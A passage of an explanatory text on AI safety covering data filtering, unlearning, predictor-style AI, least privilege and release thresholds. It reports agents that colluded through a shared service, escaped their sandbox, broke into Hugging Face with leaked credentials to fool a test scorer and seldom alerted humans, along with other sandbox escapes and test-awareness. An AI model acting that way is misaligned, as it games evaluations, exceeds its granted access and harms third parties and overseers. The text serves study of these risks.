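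Later work has concentrated on reducing the safety tax, the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, some researchers give the model safety examples that contain careful reasoning, and others freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* proposes choosing moderately difficult problems and rewarding answers that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier methods reduced the tax but left a slight loss. The survey also defines the tax as one that safety training "will inevitably" cause, although whether it is inevitable is disputed. The definition in *SAVeR²* allows the tax to be zero, so whether a tax exists has to be measured.

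Training therefore links skill and character in both directions, but the links differ in strength and a developer can weaken them. A few thousand bad examples can cause misconduct on subjects the examples don't cover, though a one-sentence explanation can prevent most of it. When safety training lowers reasoning scores, better examples can recover much of the loss. These remedies work best when the developer already knows what to look for, because someone has to describe a bad trait before inoculating against it, or recognise its absence to pick out clean examples. Tan and colleagues' general instruction about malice is encouraging because it worked on three different datasets, including one about taste in music and art. It would be less likely to help with a trait unrelated to malice, such as the warm model's reluctance to contradict people.

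## Building a model without a dangerous skill, or without goals

A developer can also leave a dangerous skill or goals out of a model while building it, instead of correcting the model afterwards. A useful assistant could be built without ever learning, for example, how to make a virus spread more easily. A thief could retrain it to obey him, but that wouldn't teach it the missing skill. A developer could also build a system that knows a great deal but has no goals, and so would have no reason to resist anyone.

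### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is to remove the texts that teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The full filter had three steps.

1. A language model read about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology and listed their characteristic terms.
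2. A program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier only for the last stage of training, where the classifier cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

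On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores did not noticeably fall on tests of unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

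The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that O'Brien and colleagues had removed. A few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on a forbidden subject, but it didn't teach the filtered models the missing biology.

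This attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so the computing power required would not stop many people, but the data required might. The test and texts that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Getting the data is a real obstacle for an amateur, but much less of one for a government laboratory that already has the material.

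Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the model was retrained and then given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a text can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is reasonable for one abstract, but less so if the model can compare 500 papers and work out which method suits the attacker's equipment.

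Filtering seems to be much less effective on dispositions. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, a developer can filter out virology, but a model could still piece together a malicious character from countless novels, histories and news reports.

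Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical skill as much as removing documents did, while harming other skills less. The effect grew with model size, and the largest models learned medicine as slowly as if they had been trained on it with 7,000 times less computing power. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been better at filling the gaps from whatever the filter missed. Rathi and Radford could still align the filtered models on medical topics, so a model apparently doesn't need to know a subject well to learn how to behave when it comes up.

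### Confining a skill to removable weights

Any filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it then flags are harmless. A higher threshold for flagging would flag fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

Gradient routing avoids some of this trade-off, because the developer can train on the dangerous text and later delete the weights reserved for learning from it. Africa and Holmes compared this method with their hidden token. Shilov and colleagues improved it with selective gradient masking, which treats each text according to its label.

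- When the text is about the dangerous subject, the whole model reads it, but the training algorithm adjusts only the reserved weights.
- When the text is clearly about something else, the algorithm sets the reserved weights to zero for that step, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- When the label is uncertain, training proceeds normally.

Suppose a model has one general weight and one reserved weight, and training on a biology article would normally raise the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The method cancels the change to the general weight and applies only the 0.1 increase to the reserved weight. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weight to zero, which removes what the model learned from the article.

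The method tolerates missing labels because the model comes to rely on the reserved weights for the dangerous subject. Later texts on that subject mostly change the same weights, even if nobody has labelled them. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the skill to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked into the general weights fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

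They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To test how thorough the removal was, they retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had kept that knowledge.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning applied to the finished model | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
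| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking therefore resisted retraining as well as the broadest filter did, and the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. But training needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge. Some of the resistance may also come from the model being slightly weaker, since in the later stages of retraining it regained the skill about as fast as an equally weak model trained with the narrow filter.

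Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. The models were far too small to do anything dangerous, so the study measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could help with a weapon. The method's practical advantage over filtering is that a single training run produces two models, one with the skill and one without, so the developer can keep the complete version for trusted researchers.

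### Leaving a skill behind in distillation

Filtering and masking must begin before training. A developer who already has a model with a dangerous skill can try unlearning, which is further training to suppress the skill. For instance, the developer might reward the model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word whenever the subject comes up.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why training a skill out of a model usually doesn't last. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other model learned it. Its weights still contained something useful for Korean,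 so a tester who saw only the outputs would have wrongly concluded that the two models had the same capabilities.

A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. This suggested a way to make unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the skill in the original model, then distils it into a fresh student. The student learns the permitted skills because they still appear in the original model's outputs, but it doesn't learn the suppressed one.

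Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, on Korean and on arithmetic, where they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division. The fresh students always resisted relearning better than models that had only undergone unlearning, but how well they resisted depended on the teacher. The best method left the arithmetic teacher with 80% accuracy on the permitted problems and 1.3% on the forbidden ones. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and that teacher's student resisted relearning less well.

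Training a fresh student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. Each weight of the damaged student is

(1 − α) × (weight of the suppressed model) + α × β × (random number)

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1, the old weight is 2 and the random number is 0.5, the new weight is 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83. A higher α made the skill harder to recover but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

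The method worked less well on a more realistic model, the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little data, 0.015% as much as its original training text.

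A student trained from random weights may also be less likely to pick up a teacher's hidden traits along with its permitted skills. In the experiments on subliminal learning, such traits passed most strongly when teacher and student began with the same weights. A student that keeps 40% of each old weight may be less protected, and nobody has yet tested one for both hidden traits and suppressed skills.

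### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Most users of an AI model never need to know which mutations help a flu virus spread through the air, but programmers often need to know whether a program can write past the end of a block of memory. Finding that fault is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Even if a developer deleted every account of a famous cyberattack from the training data, the model could still find weaknesses because it learned to read code.

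The hacking results of Lee and colleagues don't contradict this. Their test is multiple-choice, and a model can forget facts about known attacks without losing the ability to work out a new one.

Anthropic has tried to hold back hacking skill during training. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it said it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to ITPro. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model's hacking ability to be similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% with Opus 4.6 to 80.6% with Opus 4.7, The Decoder reports, and coding also improved. Selective reduction would produce this pattern, but we can't tell how much the effort contributed without a second Opus 4.7 trained in the normal way.

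Anthropic avoided training Opus 5, released in July 2026, on hacking tasks. The model improved substantially at them anyway, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5* attributes to its greater general capability. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Opus 5 found the flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, according to Quartz (2026). But Opus 5 turned its findings into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

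So general training seems to supply nearly all the skill of finding flaws, but much less of the skill of exploiting them. This makes sense because ordinary programmers look for flaws every day but rarely have to exploit them. But the two models probably differ in other ways, so the gap in exploits may not come only from the missing practice. The gap also doesn't make Opus 5 harmless, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and could give the flaws Opus 5 finds to a human expert.

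Leaving out practice is also a milder step than filtering, since the model may still have read a lot about security. A developer could measure the effect of each step by training small models on the same code, with and without security texts and with and without hacking practice. If models trained with neither still learned to exploit flaws at larger sizes, leaving both out would only delay the problem.

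Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5, which has skills close to those of Mythos 5. Classifiers detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in hacking tests. To customers, Fable 5 looks much like a model that lacks the skill, but anyone who stole its weights would have a model with the skill.

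### Knowledge without goals

If almost any level of intelligence can go with any goal, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, perhaps intelligence can also exist with no goal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in 2012, when he distinguished tools from agents. Both can calculate which action would best serve some purpose. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person, with the reasons for it and the alternatives, and lets them decide. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds the fastest route but doesn't drive the car. He thought developers could keep building tools like this as AI systems became more capable.

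But displaying an answer is an action that affects people. In the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one participant imagined a system that looks for the most reliable way to end a disease. It tells the patient that he will soon die in terrible pain, because it predicts that he will then kill himself, which would end the disease. Another participant replied that only an agent would choose its words for their effect, and that a tool would separately work out the best treatment and the clearest way to explain it. This requirement is useful, but a developer still has to train a system that meets it, and rewarding a chatbot for answers that people like trains it to choose words for their effect.

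In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent. He described a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing a circuit or checking a proof. Some would help build better services, so the collection could reach superhuman ability without any part having a long-term goal. A company works a little like this, since its accountant doesn't need to share the founder's ambitions. Drexler did not think this removed the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes such concerns are important and does not dispute it.

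The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want a system that explains and predicts the world, as a scientist does, but has no preference about what happens in it. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that it would be safe.

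At its centre is a Predictor, which receives a statement y and some context x and estimates

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that y is true, given the context and a fixed collection of data D. Two features of its training are meant to keep goals out.

The data distinguish what someone said from what is true. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data record only that the company made the announcement on a certain date. The Predictor still has to estimate whether the product is safe, as *AI Safety* (2026) explains. An ordinary language model learns to continue a boast, a lie or a plea for survival in the voice of whoever wrote it, and can pick up the writer's aims in doing so. The Predictor would instead treat the same text as evidence about the writer.

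The training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning that what happens after somebody uses a prediction cannot affect the training. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. A forecast of 90% might start a panic that ruins the bank, and a forecast of 5% might calm everyone and save it, so either forecast could turn out to be accurate. A system that learned from such results could come to steer events towards whatever was easiest to predict. The Predictor learns only from past data, so it is not rewarded when a forecast comes true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody read the forecast.

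Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted chances of harm with and without it. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if it raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the increase is about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold that answer, but it would release one that raised the chance only to 1.2%, an increase of about 0.18.

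The Predictor also estimates the harm, so the guardrail would fail if those estimates were too low. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm is very unlikely to result, because the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not favor such coordination. If a serious harm required 20 separate underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰.

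That figure is only an illustration, and it depends on the errors being independent. In Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment, adding a few directions to a model's activations made its answers worse on many subjects at once, which is a reason to doubt that the errors would be independent. If one fault in the Predictor could lower all 20 estimates, the chance of disaster would be the chance of that one fault. Bengio and colleagues could reply that Nadaf's model had learned to imitate people, including malicious ones, and that their own way of recording data should prevent this. But they give only requirements for that step, not a finished method, so nobody can yet check whether it works.

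### Whether the goals come back

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems confined to giving advice will lose out to agents, which will be both more useful and more intelligent. A company that must wait for a person to approve each step will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent because every problem is ultimately one of choosing actions. For example, a chemist who wants to understand a reaction has to decide which experiment to run next, and a system that can make that choice and learn from the result will learn more than one that only studies old results.

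Events since then have largely supported the economic half. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models act as agents because customers want it. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

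Competition matters less if a predictor doesn't have to replace agents. Bengio and colleagues suggest using their predictor for forecasting and scientific work, and as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. An agent's owner might accept a somewhat slower check, just as a bank pays for auditors. But an owner in a close race would be tempted to skip it, so the proposal may depend on laws or customers requiring the check.

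Even a system that only gives advice may recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking such a system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act on its own. The system could recommend this without wanting it, because it may be the correct answer to the question.

A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the context and repeat. The combined system pursues the goal even though the predictor has none.

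Bengio and colleagues accept this and say explicitly that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. They propose putting any agency in separate code that people can read, and having the guardrail check each action. The goal is then visible, and the owner can change it without retraining the model. The Predictor would have no reason to resist the change, but Omohundro's argument implies that an agent that held the goal itself would try to protect it.

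This is a real advantage if the Predictor has no preferences, but a developer can't assume that an existing assistant has none. In Anthropic's coin-flip experiment, Claude favoured the outcome that led to a harmless task even when it was only predicting a user's words. Putting such a model in a loop would combine the goal in the code with whatever preferences the model already had. A version of the same experiment would be a good test of any future Predictor, whose forecasts of a fair coin should stay at 50% regardless of what depends on the result.

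Readable code doesn't protect against the person who writes it, and Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their argument. The gang with stolen weights could delete the guardrail and write a loop that queries the Predictor about which attack would do the most damage. An honest Predictor would answer, unless its developer had also managed to leave out the knowledge the gang needed.

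## Tools and permissions as a source of power outside the model

Every AI agent, including one built around a predictor, needs other software to carry out its actions. The model only produces text, and its tools and permissions determine what that text can change.

Network access lets a model fetch and send data. A credential, such as a password or a digital key, lets it act as a particular user. If it can run code, it can do whatever its account on that computer allows, and if it has a budget, it can buy things or hire people. Memory lets it continue a plan after a conversation ends, and running many copies lets it try many approaches at once. A company can quickly add or remove any of these without changing the model's weights.

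### One model in three deployments

Suppose a company's database is running out of space and an employee asks a model what to delete. Once in 1,000 such jobs, the model mistakes the table of customer orders for an old copy and writes a command to delete it. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

| Deployment | What happens to the command | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | An employee reads it and decides whether to run it | The employee runs it without checking, and the company restores the orders from a backup |
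| Coding agent confined to one repository (a project's code and its history) | The agent adds it to a maintenance script, which a colleague reviews | The colleague approves the script, and the company restores the orders from a backup |
| Agent with administrator credentials | The agent runs it immediately | The agent also deletes the backups to free more space, and the orders are gone |

Over 100,000 jobs, the model makes the mistake 100 times in each deployment. If employees catch 90% of the mistakes in the chat window, the company loses the table ten times. If reviewers catch 98% in the repository, it loses the table twice. When the model has administrator credentials, the company loses the table all 100 times, possibly for good. The model's skill and character are the same in all three deployments, so testing either would not reveal this difference in losses.

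A model confined to a chat window can still cause harm if an employee pastes a command the model wrote into the database, because the command then runs with her permissions. But she has a chance to stop it first. Access also determines which dispositions can do damage. A tendency to use forbidden passwords has no effect in a chat window that contains no passwords, so the company may discover the tendency only after it gives the model a job with more access.

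### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) bases its account of AI risk on a distinction between capability and power, and defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge have given them the power to alter the climate. In a podcast interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan says power depends on both the AI system and its surroundings, and that the surroundings are "something that we control".

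Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they want to prevent a capable system from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think this can't be prevented, so they concentrate on making sure that a powerful system would act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prioritize limiting power, which they think is feasible, and doubt that training a model to behave well can be the main protection.

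Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because a model often can't tell whether it is doing harm. A persuasive email might be advertising or part of a fraud, and the difference is visible only in the software that combines the email with a list of victims. A developer could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions, but the model would then hold private data that could leak. They therefore argue that the main defences against misuse should be where the harm would happen, such as in email filters and in checks on people who order materials for biological weapons.

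They expect much the same defences to work against a model with bad aims of its own. They borrow monitoring, automatic shut-offs and reversible actions from engineering. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up agreeing to everything or a less careful competitor would win. They also expect organisations to extend access gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

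A capable enough system may, however, obtain access that nobody gave it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would seek resources under almost any goal. A system that is good at hacking has the means to get them, because hacking is largely the skill of turning a small permission into a larger one. Capability and power are hard to control separately in such a system, since its access depends on its skill as well as on what its owner has granted.

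Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defenders can put several barriers in a row. How much this helps depends on another affordance, communication. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past each of two independent barriers. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets past both is

1 − (1 − 0.001²)^1200 ≈ 0.12%

If they can share what they find, one agent's success at the first barrier lets all the others try the second. The chance becomes

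(1 − 0.999^1200)² ≈ 49%

The agents have the same skill and character in both cases, but being able to exchange messages makes a breach about 400 times as likely.

### Least privilege and its cost

The principle of least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. The agent in the example needs to read the sizes of the tables to find out what is filling the database, but it doesn't need permission to delete them. If it later has to delete something, the company can grant permission for one table for an hour and keep the deleted data for 30 days. The model would still make its mistake once in 1,000 jobs, but the company could undo it.

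Following the principle makes an agent slower and less useful. If the database fills up at three in the morning, the agent has to wait until somebody wakes up. If it asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, somebody spends almost seven hours a day checking. It is also difficult to predict what access a long, open-ended task will need, and agents are most useful for those tasks.

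Restrictions can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to contain. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files from the internet but had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into an internal service to get online, and failed. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings in this way especially often when they lacked tools or access they expected.

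Some of that probing worked, and training rewarded it because the models had completed their tasks. OpenAI found that the probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. Flaws in the model's access had therefore helped shape its dispositions. To avoid this, a developer who restricts access also has to check that the task is still possible, or reward the model for reporting that it isn't.

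### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, and it ran tens of thousands of agents at once. None of the agents had direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

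The agents used this service to leave each other messages. They also exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these credentials and further flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

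Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

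The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to get the answer to any task without exploiting the intended flaw. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

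Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail and say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

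Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in getting credentials or shared computing infrastructure, which could be useful for many purposes. They pursued the narrow goal of a high score by acquiring resources that belonged to others. This resembles what Bostrom predicted, though the agents were not seeking power for its own sake.

### What skill, disposition and access contributed

The agents were skilled enough to find flaws that the software's makers didn't know about and combine them with stolen credentials to get further into Hugging Face's systems. A less skilled model would probably have stayed inside the test environment. But the first message board, which agents set up in May, required no hacking, because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the package service.

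Communicating also let the agents do things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar skill probably couldn't have done alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents gained this power from those files, without any change to their weights.

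The investigators could read what the agents wrote as they reasoned, so the evidence about disposition is unusually direct. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. One refused completely. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where it did.

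The tasks brought out this disposition. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Participation also rose when OpenAI let the agents reason for longer. A model with the same weights might therefore have seemed well behaved in a test of short, solvable problems.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its assignment. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get, instead of the simpler set-up used for research. These are preliminary results from a company with an interest in reassuring its customers. They also don't isolate the model's disposition, because OpenAI changed both the instructions and the software. To separate their effects, it could test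 the model with the customer instructions and the research software, and then the reverse.

The agents had more access than they needed. Some needed software packages, but none needed a service through which thousands of agents could exchange messages. OpenAI says its rules balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. In early July, after agents had taken over the package service and overloaded it, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents found a different route through it to the internet.

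That is strong evidence for the objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI removed the agents' access, and they regained it. They also did not get access to Hugging Face by proving reliable in less important work. The research model was never meant for release, and it did the damage during a test of its capabilities. Some of the surroundings that mattered were outside OpenAI's control, including another company's servers and credentials that strangers had left on the internet.

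But the same events also give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and left the service in place, so this was a poor test of strict limits. It has since removed the service from that research environment and put independent network barriers around risky work. It also now lists least privilege among the basic protections that remain vital. OpenAI can test whether a model this skilled could get past the new barriers, and it says it will use its own models to look for weaknesses.

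The attack needed skill, a willingness to go beyond the assignment and a way out, and it would probably have failed if any one had been missing. It would therefore be a mistake to assign each factor a percentage of the blame, just as it would be to divide a rectangle's area between its width and its height. An experiment could measure how the risk changes when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. For example, OpenAI could repeat the test in a sealed copy of the network with only solvable tasks or without any shared service. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI has locked away the research model's weights, and even Wijk and colleagues were unable to question the model.

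The published record has other gaps. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse. They relied heavily on Sol to analyse the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI chose nearly all the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. The other agents may have tried to get out and failed, or never tried, so we can't use these figures to calculate how often an agent with an impossible task tries to escape.

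By contrast, the model in the British AISI's unsolvable hacking exercise, described earlier, failed in its attempt on the institute's own systems. AISI thought the attempt could have worked on less secure systems, which suggests that the target's defences explain much of the difference in outcome. But this was only one attempt, and the model may also have been less skilled than OpenAI's agents, or had less time and no other agents to help it.

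Monitoring came closer than any other protection to preventing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A security tool had already flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

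## Deciding who may use which version of a model

Network barriers and monitors limit what a model does in the developer's own tests. Before releasing the model, the developer must also decide who may use it and under which restraints. The developer can decide differently for each customer, because the same weights can run with or without filters and a little extra training can remove refusals.

### Capability thresholds and conduct tests

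The main release rules start from capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches the High level in a dangerous skill. At the Critical level, the company must also protect against harm during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach it. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer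 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical threshold, but had to provide stronger protection against criminals using the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. The threshold measures capability, but meeting the resulting requirements depends partly on the model's dispositions. For example, OpenAI tested how models respond when an automatic reviewer blocks one of their actions. A model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer method, and failed if it tried a similar command again or bypassed the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer.

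Anthropic also uses capability thresholds. CB-2, its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, concerns help with novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce, without the model, what test teams had done with it. The estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. He disputes a separate decision about an autonomy threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate was for a different internal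 model, though he considers the two reasonably close in capability.

Conduct more directly affected the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it held the model back to meet its safety standards and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. Astra's predecessor had already reached the highest capability level and gone on sale, so a rule based only on capability would not explain why OpenAI released that model but shelved Astra.

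The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers both kinds of evidence. The chapter lists three sources of risk: capabilities, such as skill at hacking; propensities, such as lawlessness or resistance to having one's goals changed; and affordances and other features of a model's surroundings, such as access to tools. Developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities.

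A good reason to put capabilities first is that a capability testers have brought out is available to anyone who can get the model to try, whereas good conduct in a test may not continue in another situation. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Bad conduct in a test is therefore a strong reason to delay a release, but good conduct is a weaker reason to go ahead. Releasing models merely for passing conduct tests would also favour models that had learned to recognise those tests.

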